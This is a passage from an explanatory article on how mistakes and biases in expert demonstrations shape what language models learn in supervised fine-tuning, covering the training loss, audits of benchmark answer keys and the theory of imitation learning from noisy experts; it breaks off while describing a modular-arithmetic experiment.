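# How errors and biases in expert demonstrations affect what language models learn

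## What is an expert demonstration, and how can it be faulty?

An expert demonstration is a worked response to a task, which developers use to train a language model by imitation. Examples include a solved arithmetic problem, a piece of code or an answer to a medical question. The "expert" is the person or model whose output the trained model learns to imitate, and the term implies little about skill. The trained model can therefore pick up mistakes as well as ability. Some faults have no effect on it, some reappear in its own output, and some change its behaviour well beyond the tasks where they occurred.

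### Where imitation fits in training

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. If the prompt is "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a mismatch of objectives, since capturing the statistics of language is a different goal from doing what a user wants.

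In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue the same next-token training, but on demonstrations, which makes the model more likely to answer a prompt. Researchers in imitation learning, the older field of training robots and other agents from examples, call this procedure behaviour cloning.

Two further kinds of training usually follow SFT. In preference feedback, raters compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a scoring model to those choices and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts its final answer. Both methods score what the model produces, whereas SFT supplies the exact text it should have produced.

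The number of demonstrations and their place in the training sequence have changed. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, mostly from human writers, before moving to preference feedback. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, mostly from other models. DeepSeek R1 went through SFT before its main round of reinforcement learning and again afterwards, the second time on about 800,000 samples drawn largely from the model's own improved output. So a faulty demonstration can enter at more than one point, and later training may or may not remove its effects.

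### Who writes the demonstrations

Early assistants depended on people to write example answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on data workers, describes a project in which several hundred contractors wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. AI companies look for specialists to cover specialist subjects, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports on platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with them. Much of this work now consists of grading responses. Work labelled as human may also come from AI. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that the recruiting firm Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to critique the responses of the AI they were training.

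Expert time is expensive, and *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes two substitutes. One is a stronger model. In *Agentic Proposing* (2026), the "expert" is a teacher model that composes problems, and a verifier screens them before the student imitates the teacher's work. Lambert judges that stronger models now write better demonstrations at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

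The other substitute is the learner's own output after correctness filtering, also called rejection sampling. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a model for India's JEE mathematics exam, samples four solutions to each question and keeps those whose final answer matches the known one, leaving about 350,000 solutions to around 100,000 questions. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) also starts from four attempts per question, adds further filters to the answer check and ends with about a million examples. Developers also mix sources. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines a compiled set of demonstrations with responses from the model's older checkpoints, particularly where a response should draw on what the model already knows.

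### The loss, and why it copies frequencies

Whatever the source, the training objective is the same. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the demonstration. The SFT loss for that demonstration is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring the total down over all the demonstrations. Developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers and not questions.

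This formula has no term for truth, so training raises the probability of a wrong token in a demonstration exactly as it would for a right one. Chaudhari and colleagues call SFT "behaviorist" because it replicates what people did without representing what they were trying to achieve.

Suppose that many experts answer the same question, and 70% of them write A while 30% write B. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A. Its average loss on the answer is

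−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.765 at q = 0.9, and 1.389 at q = 0.99, where each B adds a large loss. It is lowest, at 0.611, when q = 0.7, the point where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q) and the slope is zero. A model at this minimum therefore answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time if it samples from its probabilities (always choosing the most probable answer would give A every time).

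The same reasoning applies to any number of answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that minimising this loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training data and the model, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from the other. The remaining 0.611 is the entropy of the data. It reflects the experts' disagreement, and further training can't remove it.

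Because the loss is computed for each token, an early mistake also affects what the model learns from later tokens. Once a written solution contains "4 × 12 = 46", the consistent way to continue is to calculate with 46. The demonstration then trains the model on both the wrong token and the sensible tokens after it, so the model learns how often to make mistakes and how to continue after one.

A model can match the frequencies in its demonstrations exactly only if it sees many demonstrations for the same prompt and is flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss. Many datasets hold one response per prompt. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) points out that SFT then treats that response as the sole target and suppresses valid alternatives that the model would otherwise have given some probability. With such datasets, the model can learn a 70/30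 split only by pooling similar prompts, and the loss alone does not determine which prompts it treats as similar.

### Kinds of fault

A café buys 4 crates of 12 bottles and breaks 5 bottles. How many are left? The table shows a sound demonstration and six faulty ones for this problem.

| Demonstration | Working | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 − 5 = 43 | 43 |
| Random slip | 4 × 12 = 46; 46 − 5 = 41 | 41 here, some other number next time |
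| Systematic error | 12 − 5 = 7; 4 × 7 = 28, because the writer always applies a loss to every crate | 28 |
| Bias of opinion or style | Sound working, plus the writer's usual remark that cafés should give up glass | 43 |
| Omitted step | 4 × 12 = 48 | 48 |
| Wrong steps, right answer | 4 × 12 = 46; 46 − 5 = 43 | 43 |
| Right steps, wrong answer | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 − 5 = 43 | 34 |

Random and systematic errors differ in how the mistakes are distributed, and this matters because of frequency matching. Suppose the noise rate η, the share of demonstrations that are wrong, is 0.3. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over thirty different numbers, the loss is lowest when the model gives each of them a probability of 1% and gives the correct answer, 43, a probability of 70%. If every wrong demonstration instead misreads the breakage in the same way, 28 gets the whole 30%. When η is 0.6, 43 is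 still the most probable answer if the errors are scattered, at 40%, but 28 leads at 60% if they share the same misreading.

An overall noise rate can also hide a systematic error. Experts who are wrong on 5% of all problems may be wrong on every problem about breakages. A learner that can recognise these problems will minimise its loss by giving the experts' wrong answer to all of them.

A bias is an error that consistently leans in one direction. It can affect other parts of a response without affecting the answer. Lambert lists long-windedness, formatting habits and flattery of the user among the biases that human raters bring to preference comparisons, and warns that the finished model easily picks them up. Demonstrations can pass on the same habits, since the loss covers every token of a response, not only the answer.

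A writer can forget a step or do it without writing it down. The writer in the table forgot the subtraction. Another might do the multiplication mentally and write only "48 − 5 = 43", which is correct but shows the learner less of the method.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, offer a finer list of what goes wrong inside a solution. They took 601 failed attempts at school mathematics problems by a small model, OLMo-2-1B, and sorted the reasoning traces, meaning the written steps that precede an answer. Six types covered 93.51% of the failures:

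- a miscalculation
- a number that appears from nowhere
- the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing
- a genuine number from the problem in the wrong place
- an unnecessary extra step
- a forgotten step

These errors come from one small model, and human writers may well make them in different proportions. The list also doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones. Multiplying instead of dividing can be either a random slip or a fixed misunderstanding, and a reader can't tell which from a single demonstration.

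Misra and colleagues also separate the trace from the answer. They built training sets in which both were wrong, only the trace was wrong, or only the answer was wrong. Wrong traces with correct answers also arise naturally. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked every step of a model's solutions to synthetic arithmetic problems. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of the correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20, and 31.6% on those with 23. A filter on final answers would have kept all of these solutions, and it would also keep the biased demonstration in the table above.

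It is unclear whether random or systematic errors are more common in practice. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) argue in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* that errors in complex written tasks tend to be systematic, because they come from failures of reasoning or from social biases, whether the writer is a small model or a person short of time. Lambert takes the opposite view of people in his rule of thumb for preference data, which is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and model-written data is low-noise and high-bias. Both views are informed judgements, not counts of errors. Both may also be right, since a large pool of raters can often disagree on easy comparisons and still share a misconception about a hard problem.

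### What experiments measure

Demonstrations are most often measured by whether they are correct. For school mathematics, Ye and colleagues compare the final number with the known answer, and for database queries, they run the code and check the result. Open-ended instructions have no answer key, so they measure how often another model, GPT-4o, rates the response above a reference answer. Any biases in GPT-4o's ratings carry over into that measure.

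Agreement with the supervisor, meaning the person or model that supplied the demonstrations, is a separate measure from accuracy. Suppose the supervisor answers 70 of 100 test problems correctly and the trained model answers 80 correctly. With those scores, they could give the same answer on as few as 50 problems or as many as 90. Agreement is most informative on problems the supervisor gets wrong. If the trained model also writes 28 for the bottles, it has probably copied the misreading, because two independent mistakes would seldom produce the same number. Yes-or-no questions can't provide this evidence, because any two wrong answers to the same question must match.

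Researchers also test models on tasks that the demonstrations never covered, where they have to account for the effects of SFT itself. Lambert describes a street-navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025), which was designed to compare training methods, not to study bad data. After SFT on directions such as "north" and "east", the model's accuracy per step on directions such as "left" and "right" fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. Without a control, a reader could easily blame such a drop on faulty demonstrations.

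For this reason, studies often use three baselines. Comparing the trained model with the pretrained model before SFT shows whether the demonstrations helped or harmed overall. Comparing it with the supervisor that produced the demonstrations shows whether the learner has outperformed its source. Only a comparison with the same model trained on correct data shows how much harm the faults themselves did. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, models trained on a weaker model's flawed solutions outperformed that weaker model but did much worse than when they were trained on correct solutions.

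The untrained baseline needs the most care. A base model may be able to do the arithmetic but still score badly because the marking program cannot read the format of its answers, so even poor demonstrations can raise the score by teaching the format. The number of attempts also matters. Misra and colleagues report 21.99% accuracy for their untrained model with one attempt per problem, but their main results count a problem as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. Subtracting 21.99% from those results would overstate the gain from training.

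The correct-data baseline has a different weakness. It is available only for tasks with known answers, which are seldom the tasks where experts are least reliable. Ye and colleagues work around this by choosing tasks with known answers and deliberately weakening the supervision, using small models or people under time pressure. Most of the experimental evidence on the subject relies on such stand-ins, and how closely they resemble a specialist at the limit of her knowledge is an open question.

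## How often are expert solutions wrong?

AI companies seldom publish error rates for the demonstrations they buy. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from people's ratings of model-written answers and from test questions that specialists wrote to measure models. The test questions get more checking because a wrong answer key lowers the score of every model that solves the problem correctly.

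### Errors in training data

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that writes critiques pointing out errors in an answer. They ran it on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a human contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever a critique identified a problem, they asked a contractor to review the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

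The 24% covers only the "flawless" answers that CriticGPT criticized. If CriticGPT had criticized half of all the "flawless" answers, the confirmed flaws would amount to 12% of the total, plus whatever the critiques missed. Several things could explain the gap between 24% and 6%. The answers in the first group were already under suspicion, and the critiques helped contractors notice real problems. Some contractors may also have accepted false criticisms, since McAleese and colleagues found that the critics sometimes describe bugs that don't exist.

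These contractors were judging answers that a model had written, so the result shows that human reviewers miss faults but says little about how many faults human writers introduce. It still matters for any training set that relies on human approval, because "flawless" meant only that one person had not found a fault.

### Errors in test sets

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very hard questions with known answers, written by specialists in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, used one of those agents and human specialists to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on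 interpretation. Published papers can also be wrong, so a contradiction doesn't prove that the exam's answer is wrong. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organisers, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. It combined reviews by outside specialists, repeated attempts by several AI models and a final decision by in-house experts. The audit approved 668 questions (26.7%) unchanged, corrected 1,143 (45.7%) and left 689 (27.6%) as uncertain.

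The sum of the last two figures is not an error rate, because an uncertain question may be sound but need a specialist whom the team didn't have, and the recorded defects range from wrong answers to faulty notation. The eight models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original statement or answer was wrong. That suggests many of the corrections were right, although the evidence isn't fully independent, since the experts had used model answers to help decide what to revise.

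The written solutions are the part of the exam most like a demonstration. Zhai and colleagues define 19 types of defect, ten of which concern the reasoning in these solutions. Those ten include unnecessary steps, missing assumptions, rules applied in a field where they don't hold, and wrong reasoning stated with unjustified confidence. A question could pass the audit with such a flaw in its solution, because the team required only that the question statement and final answer be sound. They used the written solution to help find problems in those two parts.

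The exam's error rate probably rose because Phan and colleagues rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. A question with a wrong official answer tends to pass this test, because a model that solves it properly is marked wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models can solve 80% of the problems. The rule removes 760 of the 950 sound questions but almost none of the 50 faulty ones. About 240 questions remain, and the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. A company that buys demonstrations only for problems its model fails would run the same risk, unless it checks the answers separately.

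FrontierMath, a set of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, had an even higher error rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed 12. The hardest tier was no worse than the others, with 19 of its 50 problems (38%) corrected or removed, compared with 128 of the other 300 (43%). The changelog doesn't sort the errors by kind, so it is unclear how many were wrong solutions and how many were badly stated problems. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, and few demonstrations are likely to be that hard.

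SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in real software, using automatic tests to judge each fix. It has 500 problems, and three software engineers independently reviewed each one before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

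- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task didn't require, such as a function with one particular name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- In 5.1%, the flaws were of other kinds.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, so the rate doesn't carry over to the whole set of 500. The rate corresponds to 82 flawed problems, which means at least 16% of the whole set is flawed, even if the other 362 problems have no flaws.

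Many of the engineers' original fixes were working solutions to badly described tasks. A model trained on such descriptions and fixes would learn to add things the user never asked for.

### Why experts make mistakes

One cause of wrong answers is brief review. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question, even though the questions were designed to be hard for specialists, and didn't have to check their accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

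More time doesn't remove the problem. The contractors McAleese and colleagues asked to review code reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per example, yet they caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked the necessary specialist knowledge, and some bugs were hard to spot. The contractors could decline a task, but they did so only 4% of the time, usually because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken, and seldom because it was too hard for them.

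*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention among the sources of systematic human error, along with cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and personal assumptions. It also warns that auditors who see almost only sound work may find it hard to stay alert for a rare fault. The agenda presents this as a problem to study and does not measure its size. Fatigue would presumably make the problem worse.

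Unclear tasks produce errors even when the expert is careful and capable. With the SWE-bench descriptions, for example, an engineer could do exactly what the text asked and still fail the tests.

Some experts also hand in work that isn't their own, like the Mercor contractors who used AI to write their critiques. A demonstration produced this way contains a model's mistakes but is labeled as human work. If several contractors use the same model, they may all submit the same mistake.

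### Do experts make the same mistakes?

An error rate doesn't show whether experts fail on the same problems. Suppose two experts each get 10% of problems wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of problems. A higher percentage means their errors are correlated.

Two experts can be wrong on the same problems more often than chance predicts simply because some problems are harder than others. If both are always right on the easy half of the problems and each is independently wrong on 20% of the hard half, each has an overall error rate of 10%. Both will be wrong on 4% of the hard half, which is 2% of all problems and twice the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all problems. They needn't share a misconception for this to happen, and their wrong answers may differ. A shared misconception would also lead them to the same wrong answer, which has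 a greater effect on the learner.

A direct measurement needs several experts per problem and a reliable correct answer. The audits above offer only indirect evidence. In SWE-bench Verified, at least 82 flawed problems passed review by three independent reviewers. Either each reviewer missed many flaws or all three tended to miss the same ones, and the audit doesn't show which.

The ChatGPT ratings are also ambiguous. Second contractors rarely objected to an answer that the first had called "flawless", perhaps because few answers were bad or because both contractors missed the same flaws. The reasons McAleese and colleagues give for missed bugs make it likely that they missed some of the same ones, because a subtle bug is hard for everyone to find and contractors from one pool may well lack the same knowledge.

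### When disagreement is not error

Experts can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) show how people can disagree in this way in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, a study of Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which people compared two model responses and chose the more helpful or less harmful one. The annotators were not necessarily experts, and their choices are preference labels, not demonstrations.

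Yeh and colleagues compared each human choice with the output of eight reward models, the scoring models used for preference feedback. In 7.1% of cases, none of the models agreed with the human choice, and in another 18.7%, only one to three did. Together, these cases make up more than a quarter of the dataset.

To find out why, the researchers gave three new annotators 40 comparisons from each of four levels of agreement. The annotators explained their choices and could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The table shows the causes the researchers identified in three groups of unreliable labels.

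| Cause | No reward model agreed, and most new annotators also opposed the label | Most new annotators called both responses bad | New annotators disagreed with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
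| Both responses false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one clear mislabel, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original annotator preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. By contrast, if one response recommends shopping to a tourist and another recommends the zoo, which response is better depends on the tourist.

Mislabelling explained only 2% of the cases where the new annotators disagreed with one another. Most of the other disagreements came from personal taste or different standards for a good response. The instructions left room for such differences because, like the original Anthropic-HH instructions, they deliberately gave no strict definition of "better".

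The reward models are a questionable standard for measuring error. Suppose two responses are equally good, so neither choice is wrong, and each of the eight models picks one at random. Three or fewer models will match the human choice 36% of the time, but all eight will differ from it only 0.4% of the time. Unanimous disagreement is therefore much stronger evidence of a mistake than low agreement is.

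Even when all eight models oppose a human label, the label may be right, because the models' judgments aren't independent. Yeh and colleagues chose the models for their high scores on a single benchmark, and any preference the models share could lead all eight to oppose a reasonable human choice. The models also couldn't reject both responses, which Yeh and colleagues think helps explain why 39% of harmlessness labels had little or no support from the models, compared with 21% of helpfulness labels.

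The reward models are still a reasonable way to find labels worth rechecking, because the new annotators agreed with an original label less often when fewer of the eight models agreed with it. The proportion of plain mistakes is probably much smaller than a quarter. Even if 64% of the labels that no reward model supported were wrong, those mistakes would make up less than 5% of the dataset. Mislabels elsewhere in the data would add to that figure, and the 64% comes from a sample of at most 40 comparisons.

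## What does theory say can be learned from an expert who makes mistakes?

A training set full of mistakes can still contain enough information to work out the right answers. How much data this takes depends on whether the mistakes are random and on how many steps each demonstration has. The mathematics is simplest when each demonstration is a single yes-or-no answer.

### Single answers

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a learner that has to find a rule from labelled examples. Its illustration is a new customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage searches. Each search gives the wrong label with probability η, independently of the others, where η is below one half. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

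The true rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, since it conflicts only with the wrong ones. Now take a rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, which happens with probability

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

Every wrong rule therefore disagrees with more labels than the true rule does, by a margin of d(1 − 2η). If a rule is wrong about 20% of travellers, the margin is 20 percentage points with perfect labels. At 10% noise, the true rule disagrees with 10% of labels and the wrong one with 26%, so the margin is 16 points. At 40% noise, they disagree with 40% and 44% of labels, so the margin is 4 points.

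The number of examples a learner needs to tell two frequencies apart grows with one over the square of the margin between them. Noise at rate η therefore multiplies that number by about 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is 1.6 at 10% noise, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%, and at 50% the labels contain no information.

Angluin and Laird show that the learner doesn't have to know the noise rate η in advance, because it can estimate η from the examples as long as η is below one half. "Learnable" here means that the examples are enough to identify the rule. A practical training method may still fail to find it, because finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples can be computationally intractable.

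The result also depends on the errors being independent. Angluin and Laird contrast it with Kearns and Li's proof, in which an adversary chooses the faulty examples. If the adversary controls 10% of the examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 10%, however much data it has. Even without an adversary, an expert's misconception that affects every problem of one kind produces errors that more data cannot remove.

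Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give each answer as often as the expert does. If the expert's labels contain random errors, the model therefore repeats the expert's error rate when it samples its answers, but not when it always chooses the most probable one. The choice between these two methods matters much more in long responses.

### Mistakes that compound

In a demonstration with many steps, each step depends on the ones before it. Imitation learning researchers first studied how this affects a learner in settings where they trusted the expert completely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) builds on an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell. Under this bound, a learner that departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations that appear in the expert's demonstrations can make as many as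 H²ε mistakes on average over H steps.

The square appears because one mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went. The first mistake can occur at any of H steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and up to H more mistakes can follow it. Ross and colleagues give an exact formula for one such case. When ε is 0.1% and there are 100 steps, the learner makes about 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if a mistake had no effect on later steps.

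The symbol ε measures the learner's departures from the expert, and η measures the expert's own errors, which this early theory left out.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner attempt the task, and record each situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
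4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

The learner now sees how the expert would continue after the learner's own mistakes. DAgger guarantees that the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about uHε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches. Here u is the most loss that one departure can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to H. When a single departure ruins the attempt, u can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic in H again.

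Whether an expert can recover from a mistake in a written calculation depends on the format. An expert who takes over after "4 × 12 = 46" can write a correction, unless every line must follow from the last. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic bound, which made ordinary behaviour cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks, depends on the loss. The older analysis counted the steps at which the learner's choice differed from the expert's. Language models use the logarithmic loss, which adds up −log p over the tokens of a demonstration. This sum equals −log of the probability of the whole response, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities.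 Minimising the loss therefore fits the model to the expert's distribution of complete responses. A model that often drifted off course halfway through would often produce complete responses that the expert rarely writes, so it would not fit that distribution closely.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they bound the learner's shortfall in reward, up to a constant, by

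R log|Π| / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations and R is the highest total reward for one attempt. A policy is a rule for choosing the next step, and Π is the set of policies the learner can represent. The logarithm of the size of Π reflects how much there is to learn. The horizon H does not appear in the formula, whereas the older analysis gave RH log|Π| / n, which is H times larger.

This result has three conditions. First, the set Π must contain the expert, which is called realisability. Second, the total reward must not grow with length. This holds when a marker accepts or rejects a solution, but if every step can earn a point, R equals H and the shortfall grows linearly with H. Third, the learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

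Experts who vary their behaviour are harder to imitate. The shortfall then generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and it can again grow with the square of the horizon if rewards accumulate at every step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer horizons did not increase the shortfall. Their results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

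The guarantee compares the learner with whoever produced the demonstrations, and Foster and colleagues stress that this expert need not be optimal. If the expert solves 70% of problems, the guarantee is that the learner will solve nearly 70%. It doesn't cover whether the learner could reach the accuracy the expert would have had without mistakes.

### An expert who slips at random

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case. One way to consult the expert is on-policy distillation, in which the learner writes the response and the expert scores or corrects each step. In practice, though, this often produces better language models than supervised fine-tuning on the expert's own responses.

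Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer an explanation based on the expert's mistakes. They imagine a clean expert, π\*, whose work the learner never sees. The demonstrations come from a noisy version:

π_η = (1 − η)π\* + ην

At each step, with probability 1 − η, the noisy expert does what the clean expert would do, and with probability η it draws the step from a noise distribution, ν. Any mistake stays in the demonstration, and later steps continue from it. The learner aims to earn the reward that the clean expert would earn.

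Suppose first that the learner knows both η and ν. It can then adjust the training loss by taking each candidate policy, mixing in the known noise, and checking how well the mixture predicts the demonstrations. This recovers the noisy expert's behaviour without any penalty for length. The difficulty lies in getting from there to the clean expert. Sriraman and colleagues measure the remaining error as the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's responses and the clean expert's. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Up to a constant, it is at most

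(1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^−(H+2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The number κ limits how much more often the noise produces a step than the policies themselves do, counting only steps that the policies sometimes take. It equals 1 when the policies are deterministic, meaning that they always make the same choice in the same situation. To hold the distance fixed as demonstrations get longer, n has to grow like (1 − η)^−(H+2), which is exponential in the horizon.

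A better learning method cannot avoid this in general. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, on some tasks, any learner with only a fixed set of demonstrations needs a number of them that grows like (1 − η)^−(H+1). This exponent differs by one from the exponent in the upper bound, so the upper bound is nearly the best possible.

Their proof for deterministic experts uses two candidates who act identically until the last step, where one chooses A and the other B. Any earlier slip leads to a dead end, where both again act alike. A demonstration can therefore be used to tell the candidates apart only if its first H − 1 steps contain no slips, which has probability (1 − η)^(H−1). At the last step, the noise produces A or B with equal probability, which reduces the difference between the candidates by up to another factor of (1 − η)². Multiplying the two factors gives (1 − η)^(H+1).

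The table shows how quickly error-free demonstrations disappear when each step has the same independent chance of a slip.

| Steps | Error-free at 0.1% per step | Error-free at 1% per step | Demonstrations per error-free one, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | 152 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | about 23,000 |

At a slip rate of 1% per step, 37% of 100-step demonstrations contain no slip, but only about 4 in 100,000 of the 1,000-step ones do. For small η, the last column is close to e^(ηH), where ηH is the average number of slips per demonstration. An average of one slip multiplies the data requirement by about 2.7, and an average of ten multiplies it by more than 20,000. Filtering does not remove this requirement, because a checker that rejected every demonstration with a slip would keep only one in 23,000 of the 1,000-step demonstrations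 at the 1% rate.

These figures describe a worst case, in which nothing after a slip in a demonstration is useful for learning. The effect is usually milder in ordinary mathematics, because the steps after a slip can still be sound. The theorem shows that no method is guaranteed to avoid the exponential growth on every task, but it doesn't establish how many real tasks come close to that growth.

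### Feedback on the learner's own steps

In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the response, and at each step the noisy expert indicates what it would write next. If the expert slips at step 50, that feedback is wrong, but step 51 continues from the learner's text rather than from the expert's error. With a 1% slip rate, a 1,000-step response gives the learner about 990 pieces of correct feedback, provided that its own text stays on course.

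Sriraman and colleagues compare the learner's choices with the noisy expert's on text the learner has written. Under the same condition on κ, the distance from the clean expert is at most a constant times

(1 + ηκ) / (1 − η)²

multiplied by the distance they measure on that text. The length of the response has dropped out of the conversion factor. Leaving aside the term with κ, the factor is 1.02 at a 1% slip rate and 1.56 at 20%, whether a response has ten steps or ten thousand.

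The learner still has to make the measured distance small. For this, they designed an algorithm called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning). It gives every candidate policy a weight, writes responses with the weighted mixture, and raises the weights of the candidates that best predict the expert's feedback. To come within ε of the clean expert, NAIL needs on the order of

H² log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

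rounds of feedback, even without the condition on κ. If a response becomes twice as long, the requirement is four times as large. With fixed demonstrations, doubling the length roughly squares the exponential factor, so that 23,000 becomes more than 500 million. NAIL may not be optimal, since the matching lower bound grows with H and not with H².

A further theorem drops the assumption that the learner knows the noise. It requires a deterministic clean expert and limits how concentrated the slips can be. Let ρ be the highest probability that the noise gives to any single token. The right token then has a probability of at least 1 − η, and no wrong token has more than ηρ. The right token is sure to be in the lead when

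η(1 + ρ) < 1

If an upper limit on η is known and satisfies this condition, a variant of the algorithm recovers the clean expert. The number of rounds it takes does not depend on the horizon and is proportional to 1/(1 − η(1 + ρ))², where η is set to that limit.

This formula connects long responses with the single-answer case. If every slip produces the same wrong token, ρ is 1, the condition becomes η < 1/2, and the data needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², as in Angluin and Laird. If the slips are spread evenly over thirty tokens, ρ is 1/30 and the expert can be wrong almost 97% of the time. At a 60% error rate, scattered slips multiply the data needed by about 7, while identical slips violate the condition.

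### Two experiments with noisy teachers

Sriraman and colleagues first tested these ideas on a small artificial task. A one-layer language model reads 31 digits between 0 and 6 and writes the running total after each one, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The clean expert is a model that does this almost perfectly. For the noisy expert, each total has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random digit, and once a wrong total appears, all later totals are random. About 3 in 1,000 of the noisy expert's demonstrations are correct throughout.

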